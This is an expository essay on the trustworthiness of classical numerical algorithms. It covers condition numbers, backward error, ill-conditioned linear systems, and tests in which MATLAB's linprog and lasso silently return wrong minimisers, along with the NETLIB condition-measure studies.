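# The trustworthiness of classical numerical algorithms, alone and combined with machine learning

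## What it means to trust a numerical algorithm

A numerical algorithm is a procedure that a computer follows to find approximate numerical answers to a mathematical problem, such as the stresses in a bridge, tomorrow's air pressure, or the small set of genes that best predicts a disease. For most of the history of computing, people designed and analysed these algorithms themselves. Algorithms of this kind, with no component trained on data, are called classical. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to do some of the same work, such as reconstructing a medical image from a scanner's measurements. The networks can be fast and accurate, but they can also return false results that look right, and a tiny change in the input can alter their answer.

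These failures have also raised the question of which classical algorithms are trustworthy. Bastounis, Cucker and Hansen (2023) ask it in *When Can You Trust Feature Selection?*, noting that regulators, particularly the European Commission, now demand trustworthy algorithms. Numerical analysts, who study classical algorithms, have worried about error since the first electronic computers. Von Neumann and Goldstine (1947), in *Numerical Inverting of Matrices of High Order*, already called a computed solution "meaningless, unless there is an estimate of the total error". The field has good tools for estimating error, but they usually guarantee something narrower than a correct answer.

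### Rounding and inexact input

A computer normally stores a number in a fixed count of binary digits. In base 2 the fraction 1/3 is 0.010101…, which never ends, so the machine has to cut it off. The lecture notes *Stability of algorithms* explain that the usual 64-bit format keeps 52 binary digits of the fraction. The stored number is about $2\times10^{-17}$ less than 1/3. This error is present before any arithmetic, so the program starts from a slightly different problem than the one the user posed, and arithmetic then adds more rounding error. Irrational numbers must also be rounded, and they are common in practice. For example, the matrices used in medical imaging often contain values of the cosine function.

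*The Extended Smale's 9th Problem* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) describes a model of computation for this situation, called the inexact-input model. The program has no access to the true input. Instead, it can choose any whole number $k$ and receive an approximation whose entries are all within $2^{-k}$ of the true ones. It can repeat this with larger $k$ any number of times, and it must work for every valid choice of approximations. All arithmetic on the approximations is exact.

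Programs in the inexact-input model use exact arithmetic and can request more precise input. An ordinary floating-point program reads its input at one fixed precision, and the second part of *When Can You Trust Feature Selection?* (2023) treats such programs as a special case. If no program in the model can solve a task, ordinary software can't either, so the impossibility theorems about the Lasso and similar problems matter in practice.

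### Sensitive problems, unstable algorithms, faulty programs

When a computed answer is wrong, the fault may lie in the problem, in the algorithm or in the code. The user cannot tell which from the wrong number alone.

A problem is sensitive if its exact answer reacts strongly to small changes in the data. The condition number measures this. For a function $f$ of one variable, Higham (2020), in *What is Numerical Stability?*, defines it as

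$$\mathrm{cond}_f(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to0}\;\sup_{|\Delta x|\le\epsilon|x|}\frac{|f(x+\Delta x)-f(x)|}{\epsilon\,|f(x)|},$$

the largest factor by which a very small relative change in $x$ can grow on its way to the answer. With a condition number of 1,000, an error of one part in a million in the data can become one part in a thousand in the result. No algorithm is involved yet; a perfect computer would face the same sensitivity.

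An algorithm is unstable if it adds errors that the problem's sensitivity cannot explain. The school formula for quadratic equations is an example. Suppose we use it to solve $x^2-100.1x+1=0$, working to four significant digits. The square of 100.1 rounds to 10,020; subtracting 4 and rounding gives 10,020 again; its square root rounds to 100.1. The smaller root then comes out as $(100.1-100.1)/2=0$. The true value is about 0.009991, and the equation is not sensitive, because its two roots lie far apart. The same arithmetic gives an accurate answer if we first compute the larger root, 100.1, and then use the fact that the two roots multiply to 1, which gives $1/100.1$, or 0.009990, for the smaller root.

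A program is faulty if its code does not carry out the intended algorithm, or if its exit flag, which is meant to show whether the solver succeeded, indicates success after a failure. Theorems about sensitivity and stability don't rule out either fault, because they describe the mathematical algorithm rather than its code.

The theory of the first two faults grew out of a belief, held by many mathematicians in the 1940s, that rounding errors would ruin Gaussian elimination, the standard method of solving linear equations by removing one unknown at a time. The statistician Harold Hotelling had argued that solving $n$ equations requires about $0.6n$ extra decimal digits, or 90 for 150 equations. Turing (1948), in *Rounding-Off Errors in Matrix Processes*, showed that error growth on this scale is exceptional. He found that the "ill-conditioning" of the matrix chiefly limits the accuracy, and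 he defined this term and gave a number to measure it. The modern version of that number for a matrix $A$ is $\kappa(A)=\|A\|\,\|A^{-1}\|$, where the bars measure the size of a matrix.

Higham (2019), in *Who Invented the Matrix Condition Number?*, traces both the term and the formula to Turing's paper. Von Neumann and Goldstine had independently used an equivalent quantity for one class of matrices, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. Their estimates were far less pessimistic than Hotelling's. They estimated that a computer can usually invert a matrix of order 150 with a loss of about 12 decimal digits. Higham also mentions an electrical calculating machine of 1933 that could not cope with ill-conditioned equations but whistled sharply when it failed to settle, which is more warning than much later software has given.

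Turing's example shows that sensitivity depends on how one writes a problem. He started from the equations $1.4x+0.9y=2.7$ and $-0.8x+1.7y=-1.2$, then replaced the first with the second plus a hundredth of the first, which gives $-0.786x+1.709y=-1.173$. The new pair has the same solution, but its equations are nearly identical, so solving them with rounded arithmetic will almost certainly give a less accurate answer.

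### A small residual and a wrong answer

The other half of the theory is backward stability, developed mostly by James Wilkinson, a colleague of Turing's at Britain's National Physical Laboratory. In *Some Comments from a Numerical Analyst*, Wilkinson (1970) describes the calculation that first puzzled him. During the war he had to solve twelve linear equations on a desk calculator, working to ten decimals. He lost significant figures along the way, and by the end he was sure that at most six digits of his answer could be right. Yet when he substituted the answer back into the equations, all twelve agreed to ten figures. He told his superior that he had the exact solution for a right-hand side that differed from the given one only in the tenth figure.

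That remark already contains the idea of backward error. The forward error of a computed answer is its distance from the true answer. The backward error is the smallest change in the data that would make the computed answer exactly right. Numerical analysts call an algorithm backward stable if its backward error is always small, on the order of the rounding error in a single number. Hammarling and Higham caution that Wilkinson recognised backward error as a general tool only later, while computing eigenvalues on an early computer, and that he credited von Neumann and Goldstine with the first analysis of this type.

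*What Is Backward Error?* (Higham, 2020) gives the rule of thumb that the forward error is at most roughly the condition number times the backward error. If the backward error is no bigger than the uncertainty in the data, the answer is as good as anyone can expect. This is a reasonable standard, and most of scientific computing relies on it. However, a small backward error guarantees only that the answer solves a nearby problem, and the user may care about the one actually posed.

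For linear equations the argument takes only a few lines. Let $x$ be the true solution of $Ax=b$ and $x_a$ a computed one. The residual $r=b-Ax_a$ is what is left over when $x_a$ goes back into the equations. Since $b=Ax$, we have $r=A(x-x_a)$ and so $x-x_a=A^{-1}r$, which gives

$$\|x-x_a\|\le\|A^{-1}\|\,\|r\|.$$

From $b=Ax$ it also follows that $\|b\|\le\|A\|\,\|x\|$, or $1/\|x\|\le\|A\|/\|b\|$. Multiplying the two inequalities gives the bound

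$$\frac{\|x-x_a\|}{\|x\|}\;\le\;\kappa(A)\,\frac{\|r\|}{\|b\|}.$$

The relative error is at most the condition number times the relative residual. A small relative residual therefore proves that the answer is accurate when the condition number is near 1, but proves very little when it is large.

Consider the system

$$0.835x+0.667y=0.168,\qquad 0.333x+0.266y=0.067.$$

The exact solution is $x=1$, $y=-1$. Suppose a solver returns $x=0.333$, $y=-0.165$ instead. Substituting these values gives exactly 0.168 in the first equation, as required, and 0.066999 instead of 0.067 in the second. The residual is one millionth, so anyone checking the result by substitution would accept it, yet $y$ is off by 0.835, more than four fifths of its true magnitude.

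This happens because the two equations describe almost the same line. The determinant of the matrix is $-0.000001$, so the inverse has entries in the hundreds of thousands. If we measure a vector by its largest entry, then $\|A\|=1.502$ and $\|A^{-1}\|=1{,}168{,}000$, and the condition number is about 1.75 million. The relative residual is $0.000001/0.168$, or about $6\times10^{-6}$. The condition number times the relative residual is a little over 10, so the bound allows an error about ten times the size of the solution.

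The false answer also has a tiny backward error, about 1.5 parts in a million by the formula $\|r\|/(\|A\|\,\|x_a\|+\|b\|)$ from the notes *Backward error and condition number of linear systems of equations*. If the coefficients are measurements good to three decimals, nobody could say that this answer is worse than the exact one. If someone had read the last number as 0.066 instead of 0.067, the *exact* solution would have been $x=-666$, $y=834$. But if the coefficients are exact, the answer is wrong, and a good solver in 64-bit arithmetic would get around ten digits right.

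Larger systems can behave the same way even when their coefficients look ordinary. *Example of an ill-conditioned linear system* gives five equations whose coefficients are the fractions from 1/2 to 1/10. One approximate solution leaves a residual of only 0.00001 in every equation, but its third entry is $-12.4$ when the true value is 2.52.

### Linear programs, basis pursuit and the Lasso

Much of the recent work on trust concerns optimisation, where the task is to find a point that minimises some quantity. Three problems come up often. In each, $A$ is a given matrix, $y$ is a given vector and $x$ is the unknown vector.

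A linear program minimises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities:

$$\min_x\ \langle c,x\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad Ax=y,\ x\ge0.$$

Planners use it to find the cheapest way of meeting a set of demands, with $c$ holding the costs. Basis pursuit looks for the vector with the smallest sum of absolute entries, written $\|x\|_1$, that fits the measurements to within a tolerance $\delta$:

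$$\min_x\ \|x\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|Ax-y\|_2\le\delta.$$

In medical imaging it can recover a picture from fewer measurements than the picture has pixels, provided that the picture has a description with few non-zero numbers. The Lasso, which goes back to the statistician Robert Tibshirani, turns the constraint into a penalty of strength $\lambda$:

$$\min_x\ \|Ax-y\|_2^2+\lambda\|x\|_1.$$

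The penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The positions of the nonzero coefficients form the support set, which a geneticist, for example, interprets as the genes that matter.

In all these uses people want the minimiser, the point itself, and not just the minimum value. Bastounis and colleagues stress in the paper on Smale's problem that much of the classical theory is about the value, and that a point whose value is close to the minimum need not be close to a minimiser. A two-feature Lasso problem from *When Can You Trust Feature Selection?* illustrates this. It has one measurement, $y=1$, with matrix $A=(1-\epsilon,\ 1)$ and $\lambda=0.1$. The second feature is a slightly better predictor than the first, so the unique minimiser is $(0,\,0.95)$ and the correct support set is {2}.

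Let $\epsilon$ be one millionth. The objective is 0.0975 at the true minimiser and about one ten-millionth larger at $(0.95,\,0)$, which selects the wrong feature. Checking the objective value would hardly distinguish the two points, and MATLAB's lasso routine did select the wrong feature here. If the first entry were $1+\epsilon$, that feature would be the right one. At $\epsilon=0$ the features tie, and researchers call such an input ill-posed. Condition numbers in optimisation are commonly defined as one over the distance to the nearest ill-posed input, so they are infinite at the tie.

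Backward stability loses most of its value here. A backward stable algorithm gives the exact answer to a slightly changed problem, which is often close enough for a temperature or a stress. But a support set is discrete, so it is either correct or incorrect. The exact support set for slightly changed data may be {1}, in which case the geneticist follows up the wrong gene.

### Trustworthy algorithms, hallucination and non-robustness

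Bastounis, Cucker and Hansen therefore use a stricter standard. If a problem has discrete answers, a trustworthy algorithm gives a correct answer whenever it halts. If the answers vary continuously, the user chooses an accuracy $\epsilon>0$ beforehand, and whenever the algorithm halts, it must return something within $\epsilon$ of a correct answer.

Because of the condition "if it halts", a program that runs forever on every input satisfies the definition, even though it is useless. Some condition of this kind is necessary, however, because no algorithm that reads its data inexactly can find the correct support set for every Lasso input. The standard is also harder to meet than backward stability, since a backward stable solver may return $(0.333,\,-0.165)$ for the linear system above without any warning.

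The terms used for AI failures apply fairly well to classical numerical algorithms. A hallucination is a plausible but wrong output that comes with no warning. A network hallucinates when it adds a crisp, realistic detail to a scan that is not present in the patient. By the same definition, a linear solver hallucinates when it returns $(0.333,\,-0.165)$ and reports success, as does a Lasso routine that selects the wrong feature without warning. The calculating machine that whistled did not hallucinate, because the whistle was a warning.

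A method is non-robust if a small change in its input that should not matter causes a large change in its output. The jump in the solution of the linear system from $(1,-1)$ to $(-666,834)$ is not an example, because the exact answer changed and a method should reflect that change. The quadratic formula, which is centuries older than any neural network, is non-robust in four-digit arithmetic. It gives 0.01 for the smaller root of $x^2-100x+1=0$, which is nearly right. If 100 changes to 100.1, the true root shifts by a tenth of one per cent, but the computed root drops to zero.

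The analogy between classical solvers and neural networks is loose in one important way, because a solver follows a stated specification while a network follows its training data. The formula for the Lasso, for example, defines the correct vectors for every possible input, even if no one can compute them. Training examples do not determine the correct output for an input unlike any of them, so one has to go back to the task the designers had in mind. A user can therefore check a linear solver's output by substituting it into the equations, and can bound its error given the condition number, but often has to check an image-reconstruction network against a ground truth obtained some other way. This difference shrinks when the network's task has its own equation. For instance, a neural operator is a network trained to map an equation's data to its solution, so a user can also check its output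 by substitution.

A specification can also be wrong, because the mathematical problem only idealises the real one. Von Neumann and Goldstine put this first in their list of the sources of error, ahead of faulty measurements, truncated formulas and rounding, but left it to the science in which the problem arose. The second part of *When Can You Trust Feature Selection?* similarly distinguishes two errors for the Lasso: a recovery error, where the true minimiser picks out the wrong features, and a numerical error, where the software misses the minimiser. With a classical method, one can at least ask which of the two has happened. With a trained network, they are much harder to separate, because the same training shapes both its model of the world and how it computes an answer.

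## Tests of standard solvers on problems with known answers

Because a classical solver follows a stated specification, anyone can test it on a problem small enough to solve by hand. Bastounis and colleagues did this in their paper on Smale's problem, mostly with routines from the commercial numerical software MATLAB. In each of their tests, two quite different points are nearly optimal.

### A linear program with two corners

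The linear program has two unknowns and a small positive parameter $d$:

$$\min_x\ x_1+x_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_1+(1-d)x_2=1,\quad x_1,x_2\ge0.$$

The equation gives $x_1=1-(1-d)x_2$, so the objective equals $1+d\,x_2$. This is smallest at $x_2=0$, so the unique minimiser is $(1,0)$, with a minimum value of 1. The feasible points form a line segment from $(1,0)$ to $(0,\,1/(1-d))$. The ends are about $\sqrt2\approx1.4$ apart, but the objective rises only from 1 to about $1+d$ between them.

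MATLAB's routine for such problems, linprog, offered three algorithms at the time. The default, dual-simplex, searches among the corners of the region the constraints allow, which here are the two ends of the segment. The other two, interior-point and interior-point-legacy, approach the solution through the region's interior. The table gives the distance between the point each algorithm returned and the true minimiser.

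| $d$ | dual-simplex | interior-point | interior-point-legacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2^{-1}$ | 0 | 0 | $6.0\times10^{-12}$ |
| $2^{-15}$ | 0 | 0 | $3.0\times10^{-5}$ |
| $2^{-20}$ | 0 | 0 | $7.0\times10^{-7}$ |
| $2^{-24}$ | 0 | 0 | $7.1\times10^{-8}$ |
| $2^{-26}$ | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.12 |
| $2^{-28}$ | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.46 |
| $2^{-30}$ | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.71 |

Two of the algorithms are exact down to $d=2^{-24}$, about $6\times10^{-8}$. At $2^{-26}$, about $1.5\times10^{-8}$, both return the wrong end of the segment. The legacy algorithm's error grows gradually to 0.71, half the length of the segment, so its last answer lies in the middle. In all 21 runs the exit flag was 1, which indicates success. MathWorks explains in a worked example in its MATLAB manual that this value means the solution "is reliable".

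Input rounding cannot explain the failure. Since $d$ is a power of two, the machine stores $1-d$ exactly. At $d=2^{-26}$ the two objective values are 1 and 1.000000015, which 64-bit arithmetic easily distinguishes. A program that compared the two ends would get the right answer even at $d=2^{-30}$.

The stopping rule explains more. Suppose the simplex method has reached the wrong corner. Raising $x_1$ by one unit lowers $x_2$ by $1/(1-d)$, so the objective changes by

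$$1-\frac{1}{1-d}=-\frac{d}{1-d}.$$

This rate of change is the reduced cost of $x_1$. In exact arithmetic, a negative reduced cost here means that a better point exists. Because of rounding error, real solvers have to accept slightly negative reduced costs. The default tolerance for dual-simplex was $10^{-7}$, according to MathWorks, so the wrong corner counted as optimal once $d$ fell below about that value. The wrong corner would already have counted as optimal at $d = 2^{-24}$, but the solver happened to return the right one.

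The tolerance explains why linprog accepted the wrong corner, but not how it reached that corner. One possible cause is a deliberate perturbation. MathWorks' *Linear Programming Algorithms* says that the dual simplex code first changes the objective slightly to avoid trouble with ties, later undoes the change, and then repairs the solution only if the reduced costs fail the test. Another possible cause is presolve, which simplifies the problem before the main algorithm starts. Two very different algorithms gave identical results, which suggests that presolve determined both. The results also switch at about $2^{-26}$, the square root of the machine precision $2^{-52}$, and programmers often treat differences below this size as zero.

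The legacy algorithm instead stops when a sum of relative errors, including an estimate of the error in the objective, falls below $10^{-8}$. In its three worst answers, the objective was at most about $1.3\times10^{-9}$ too high, which is well within the tolerance.

### A Lasso problem with two similar features

The Lasso test has two features, with three measurements of each:

$$a_1=\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}-d,\ -\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}-d,\ 2d\right),\qquad a_2=\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2},\ -\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2},\ 0\right).$$

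Bastounis and colleagues scaled both features to the same length and set the penalty $\lambda$ to 0.1. The quantity to predict equals $a_2$, so the second feature predicts it perfectly. The first feature has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{1+6d^2}$ with the second, or about $1-3d^2$, so it predicts slightly less well, and the true minimiser uses only the second feature.

MATLAB's lasso routine has no exit flag, but it can issue a warning. Bastounis and colleagues ran it with its default settings, then with the tolerance tightened to machine precision, and finally with the iteration limit also raised to $2^{52}$.

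| $d$ | Default settings | Tight tolerance | Tight tolerance, limit raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2^{-1}$ | error $10^{-16}$ | error $10^{-16}$ | error $10^{-16}$ |
| $2^{-7}$ | error 0.68, no warning | error $2\times10^{-16}$ in 0.02 s | error $2\times10^{-16}$ in 0.02 s |
| $2^{-15}$ | error 1.17, no warning | error 1.17 in 0.33 s, warning | error $10^{-11}$ in 1,381.5 s |
| $2^{-20}$ | error 1.17, no warning | error 1.17 in 0.33 s, warning | no output after 12 hours |
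| $2^{-24}$, $2^{-26}$ | error 1.17, no warning | error 1.17 in 0.34 s, warning | no output after 12 hours |
| $2^{-28}$, $2^{-30}$ | error 1.17, no warning | error 1.17 in under 0.01 s, no warning | error 1.17 in under 0.01 s, no warning |

An error of 1.17 is consistent with the routine choosing the wrong feature. In MATLAB's units and with its penalty scaling, the correct coefficients are about $(0,\,0.83)$, and $(0.83,\,0)$ is 1.17 away. With default settings, the routine starts to fail at $d=2^{-7}$, or about 0.008, where the two features have a correlation of 0.9998. This near-tie is much milder than the one on which linprog failed.

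The run times result from the routine's use of coordinate descent. It adjusts one coefficient at a time while holding the others fixed, and passes through the list of features repeatedly. The first step gives nearly all the weight to the first feature, because it comes first and is almost as good as the second. Each later pass shifts a fraction of roughly $6d^2$ of the weight to the second feature, which is the correct one. MathWorks' *Lasso or elastic net regularization for linear models* gives a default tolerance of $10^{-4}$. At $d=2^{-15}$ a pass moves less than one part in 100 million, so by default the routine stops almost at once.

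With the tight tolerance, the routine runs to its default limit of 100,000 passes and then warns the user. The updates imply that the wrong coefficient reaches zero after about $0.4/d^2$ passes, which is about 6,400 for $d=2^{-7}$ and 420 million for $d=2^{-15}$. Since 100,000 passes took 0.33 seconds, 420 million should take about 1,390 seconds, close to the measured 1,381.5. At $d=2^{-20}$ the routine would need about 16 days.

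At $d=2^{-28}$, 64-bit arithmetic rounds the correlation to exactly 1, so the program cannot distinguish the features. It stops immediately with the wrong one and gives no warning at any setting.

The example with matrix $A=(1-\epsilon,\ 1)$, where lasso selected the wrong feature when the gap $\epsilon$ was one millionth, is one of a series in the first part of the feature-selection paper. The true minimiser is $(0,\,0.95)$ for the whole series. Lasso rarely returns exact zeros in such cases, so Bastounis and colleagues set every coefficient below 0.01 to zero before determining the support set.

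| Gap $\epsilon$ | Computed coefficients | Selected features |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-1}$, $10^{-2}$, $10^{-3}$ | $(0,\ 0.95)$ | {2}, correct |
| $10^{-4}$ | $(0.45,\ 0.5001)$ | {1, 2}, wrong |
| $10^{-5}$ | $(0.9,\ 0.05)$ | {1, 2}, wrong |
| $10^{-6}$ | $(0.945,\ 0)$ | {1}, wrong |

The coefficients sum to about 0.95 in every row, and less of that total has reached the second feature when the gap is smaller. In the last row, the second feature probably had a coefficient of about 0.005, which the cut-off removed.

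A gap of $10^{-4}$ can easily occur in real data. For example, two columns may agree to four digits if they record the same quantity in different units, with different rounding. An ordinary planning problem seems less likely to have two costs that differ by one part in 60 million, so the Lasso results matter more in practice than the linprog results.

### Random data

To test whether these inputs are rare and found only by deliberate search, Bastounis and colleagues also drew inputs at random. They used a single measurement and $N$ features, so the matrix $A$ is a list of random numbers $a_1,\dots,a_N$, and they set $y$ to one of these numbers, chosen at random.

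The right answer is still easy to find by hand. For basis pursuit with no tolerance for noise, the task is to satisfy $a_1x_1+\dots+a_Nx_N=y$ with the smallest possible sum of absolute entries. Any solution obeys

$$|y|=\Big|\sum_j a_jx_j\Big|\le\max_j|a_j|\,\sum_j|x_j|.$$

The sum is therefore at least $|y|/\max_j|a_j|$, and it reaches this bound only when all the weight is on the entry with the largest absolute value. The Lasso picks the same feature unless the penalty is so strong that it sets every coefficient to zero, so the solver only has to find the largest $|a_j|$.

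The tests consisted of 1,200 trials per setting, with numbers drawn from uniform, normal and exponential distributions. They used spgl1, a well-established solver, for basis pursuit, with up to 1,000 iterations, and MATLAB's routine for the Lasso, with $\lambda=0.01$ and the default limit on iterations. All accuracy parameters were set to machine precision. A trial counted as a success if every entry of the computed solution was within 0.01 of the true value.

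With uniform entries, the success rate of spgl1 falls towards zero as $N$ grows, and Bastounis and colleagues state that their methods can prove that the limit is exactly zero. With the other two distributions, the success rate first falls but must eventually rise towards 1, because the entries of the true minimiser shrink until a program that always returned zero would count as correct. This recovery requires an impractically large $N$. With exponential entries, the largest entry would have to be about 100 times a typical one, which takes roughly $10^{30}$ features.

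The feature-selection paper has a similar but stricter test, which requires the support set to be exactly right. Bastounis and colleagues set the measurement to 1 and $\lambda$ to 0.01, and increased $N$ from 10 to 10,010 in steps of 10. They ran 500 trials for each $N$ and each of three distributions, about 1.5 million Lasso problems in total. They tried two cut-offs for treating a coefficient as zero, $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-12}$. For large $N$, MATLAB's routine did best on exponential data, worse on normal data and worst on uniform data.

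The gap between the largest and second-largest numbers explains this order. For exponential entries with mean 1, the average gap is 1 however long the list. For the normal entries, which had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.01, the gap is about $0.01/\sqrt{2\ln N}$, or 0.002 for 10,000 features. For uniform entries between 0 and 1, it is about $1/N$, or 0.0001, which is the gap at which lasso began to fail in the two-feature example. Bastounis and colleagues define a condition number for the Lasso based on the same idea, and its median was higher in the trials that MATLAB got wrong.

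These tests show that the solvers can fail without maliciously chosen inputs. They are weaker evidence of how often a working statistician will meet such a failure. With one measurement and thousands of features, even perfect arithmetic could not reveal which features matter, so nobody would run such a study. The second part of the feature-selection paper proves that a different algorithm, designed by its authors, finds the right features with high probability when the data are standard Gaussian and there are enough measurements.

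### Current solvers

The linprog results come from software that MathWorks has since replaced. According to the University of Edinburgh's *HiGHS in MATLAB*, MathWorks made HiGHS, an open-source solver developed at the university, MATLAB's default for linear programs in release R2024a, in March 2024. HiGHS is also the default in SciPy, a widely used scientific library for Python. MathWorks' *linprog*, the manual page for release R2026b, no longer lists the old dual simplex algorithm, and it describes an interior-point algorithm that now uses HiGHS for its presolve step. Of the three algorithms in the test, only interior-point-legacy has kept its name and description.

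Nobody appears to have published a rerun of these tests on HiGHS, although the two-variable linear program would take only a few minutes. According to HiGHS's *Feasibility and optimality*, the simplex solver reports a solution as optimal if no variable and no reduced cost is below $-10^{-7}$. The reduced cost at the wrong corner is $-d/(1-d)$, so HiGHS could return that corner as optimal for any $d$ below about $10^{-7}$, depending on the path the solver takes. A user can tighten the tolerance, but only to $10^{-10}$ according to HiGHS's *List of options*, and the wrong corner still meets that tolerance when $d$ is $2^{-34}$ or smaller.

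Other solvers allow similar errors. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (Bach, Black and colleagues, 2025) draws on the source code of HiGHS and of Glop, another open-source solver, the manuals of the commercial solvers Gurobi and MOSEK, and interviews with developers. It concludes that a solver may return any point that meets the constraints and the optimality conditions to within its tolerances. The default tolerance in Glop and Gurobi is $10^{-6}$, which would allow the wrong corner once $d$ is about $2^{-20}$ or smaller. Solvers also deliberately add random perturbations of about the same size as the tolerances, because this makes them faster.

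The status report has improved in some respects. HiGHS includes a method called PDLP, which is not based on corners, and the documentation warns that its stopping rule can give "a misleading claim of optimality". HiGHS therefore rechecks PDLP solutions with a stricter measure and may downgrade the status from "optimal" to "unknown". On MathWorks' user forum, the thread *Chasing what is wrong with 'dual-simplex-highs' in linprog* describes a problem on which the new default stopped prematurely and returned nothing. The solver signalled the failure with exit flag 0, so this was not a hallucination.

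One large comparison suggests that rounding rarely spoils the result on ordinary problems. *An Efficient Parametric Linear Programming Solver and Application to Polyhedral Projection* (2019) describes a program that computes polyhedra, the many-dimensional counterparts of polygons, using the open-source solver GLPK. GLPK accepts violations of the constraints up to $10^{-7}$, so it can report a solution where none exists. For example, two non-negative numbers cannot add up to $-10^{-8}$ or less, but GLPK can accept two zeros because they miss this condition by only $10^{-8}$. In a comparison with the established library NewPolka on about 1.75 million polyhedra, the program lost a face to rounding errors in only three. It now checks GLPK's answers in exact arithmetic.

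### The minimum value and the minimiser

A developer of linprog could object that the solver did nothing wrong, because at $d=2^{-26}$ the objective value at the wrong corner is only $1.5\times10^{-8}$ above the minimum, and few users ask for more accuracy than that. If the objective were a cost in billions of euros, choosing the wrong corner would cost 15 euros too much.

This is a good defence for planning problems. A company that wants the cheapest way of meeting its demands has no reason to care which of two equally cheap plans it gets, even if the plans are very different. In that case the error of 1.4 has no consequences, and Bastounis and colleagues are too harsh in calling it a complete failure.

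However, the defence credits the solver with a promise about the objective value, while the simplex test is about reduced costs. The two are related as follows. Let $x$ be the corner that the solver returns, $x^*$ the true minimiser and $s$ the vector of reduced costs at $x$. If $x$ satisfies the equations exactly, then

$$\langle c,x\rangle-\langle c,x^*\rangle=-\langle s,x^*\rangle\le 10^{-7}\sum_i x^*_i,$$

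because no reduced cost is below $-10^{-7}$ and no entry of $x^*$ is negative. The error in the value can therefore grow with the size of the solution. If the right-hand side of the test problem were a million instead of 1, the wrong corner would have exactly the same reduced cost, but its value would be 0.015 too high. That is still tiny next to a million. In a model where large costs and revenues nearly cancel, it could be a noticeable share of the profit.

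Bastounis and colleagues reply that in imaging and feature selection, users want the minimiser itself. The importance of the error differs between the two cases.

In imaging, basis pursuit fits the measurements only to within a tolerance $\delta$, because they contain noise, so even the exact minimiser only approximates the true picture. Researchers usually assume that the measurement matrix satisfies a condition such as the robust nullspace property, which prevents two different pictures with few non-zero entries from producing nearly the same measurements. The error of the exact minimiser is then at most proportional to $\delta$. Bastounis and colleagues prove that the accuracy an algorithm can guarantee is also proportional to $\delta$, and they accept that a user needs nothing better. The same condition ensures that a picture which fits the data and nearly minimises the objective is close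 to the true one, so an algorithm that guarantees a nearly optimal objective value also guarantees a picture close to the minimiser. These results are only partly reassuring, because the constant in Bastounis and colleagues' guarantee is above 240.

The reply is strongest for feature selection. At a gap of $10^{-4}$, the coefficients lasso computed give an objective value only 0.0000045 above the minimum of 0.0975, yet their support set is wrong. No tolerance on the objective value can rule out this error for all inputs, because the difference in value between choosing the right feature and the wrong one can be arbitrarily small.

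A more accurate solver would not always help a geneticist. If two genes agree to four digits in data accurate to only three, the data do not determine which is the better predictor, and the next batch of measurements could change which gene the exact solution selects. A warning that the two genes are nearly tied would help. With its default settings, lasso gave no such warning in any test on the three-measurement problem, even when it chose the wrong feature.

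## Failures in benchmark collections and in deployed software

Bastounis and colleagues built the problems on which linprog and lasso failed, so their tests don't show how often problems from practice have the same weakness. Two studies measured how small changes in the data affect the problems in NETLIB, a public collection of 98 linear programs from industry and academic work. Its largest problems have about 9,000 variables and 3,000 constraints, which is small by current standards, but researchers have tested solvers on the collection for decades.

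### Linear programs on the edge of having no solution

Ordóñez and Freund (2003), in *Computational Experience and the Explanatory Value of Condition Measures for Linear Optimization*, asked how close each problem is to becoming unsolvable. The data of a linear program are its matrix $A$, its right-hand side $b$ and its costs $c$. Let $\rho_{\text{primal}}$ be the size of the smallest change in these data after which no point satisfies the constraints. Every linear program also has a dual, a companion problem whose feasible points give bounds on the optimal value. Let $\rho_{\text{dual}}$ be the size of the smallest change after which the dual has no feasible point. The condition measure is

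$$C=\frac{\max\{\|A\|,\|b\|,\|c\|\}}{\min\{\rho_{\text{primal}},\,\rho_{\text{dual}}\}}.$$

The condition number of a linear program is infinite if an arbitrarily small change in the data can leave the program or its dual without a feasible point. Ordóñez and Freund dropped nine of the 98 problems in the Netlib collection, five because of their format and four because the computation did not converge. They computed the condition numbers of the other 89 twice, once as distributed and once after preprocessing by the commercial solver CPLEX.

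| | As distributed | After preprocessing |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite condition measure | 63 (71%) | 17 (19%) |
| A tiny change can remove every feasible point | 61 | 16 |
| … because of dependent equations | 21 | 0 |
| … because of implied reverse inequalities | 40 | 16 |

Both causes are easy to reproduce. If a problem contains $x+y=1$ and $2x+2y=2$, the second equation is redundant. Changing its right-hand side to 2.000001 makes the two equations contradict each other. An implied reverse inequality is a constraint that the other constraints force to hold with equality. For example, if $x\ge0$, $y\ge0$ and $x+y\le0$, the only feasible point is $(0,0)$, and lowering the right-hand side of the last constraint to minus one billionth leaves no feasible point. Preprocessing deletes redundant equations and resolves many of these hidden equalities, which explains the drop from 63 problems to 17.

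The figure of 71% therefore reflects how people write linear programs more than how hard the problems are. CPLEX's interior-point method solved all 89 preprocessed problems in 8 to 48 iterations. The definition also lets nearly every coefficient change, including the ones and zeros used to state that the flow into a warehouse equals the flow out, which are known exactly. Ordóñez and Freund kept only the upper and lower bounds on the variables fixed. They give a two-variable problem whose condition measure is 171,200 if the bounds count as ordinary constraints. Shifting the variables turns the bounds into sign conditions and reduces the measure to 445 without changing the solution, just as Turing's solution stayed the same when he rewrote his pair of equations.

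Among the 72 problems with a finite measure after preprocessing, the values ranged from about 400 to about $10^{11}$. The logarithm of the measure accounted for 42% of the variation in the number of iterations, more than any other problem property that Ordóñez and Freund tried. It is thus a fair predictor of the number of iterations, but they did not compare it with the accuracy of the answers.

A solver can return the wrong minimiser even when the condition measure is good. This happened with the two-corner linear program, where linprog returned the wrong corner. Making that program infeasible requires lowering the right-hand side from 1 to below 0, a change of size 1. The distance for the dual is also 1, and the size of the data is 2 in the norms that Ordóñez and Freund use. The condition measure is therefore 2 however close the tie between the corners, although the solver's answer was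 off by 1.4. Their measure depends on how far the data are from making the problem unsolvable, which a near-tie between two solutions does not affect. The share of NETLIB problems with such a near-tie could be higher or lower than 71%.

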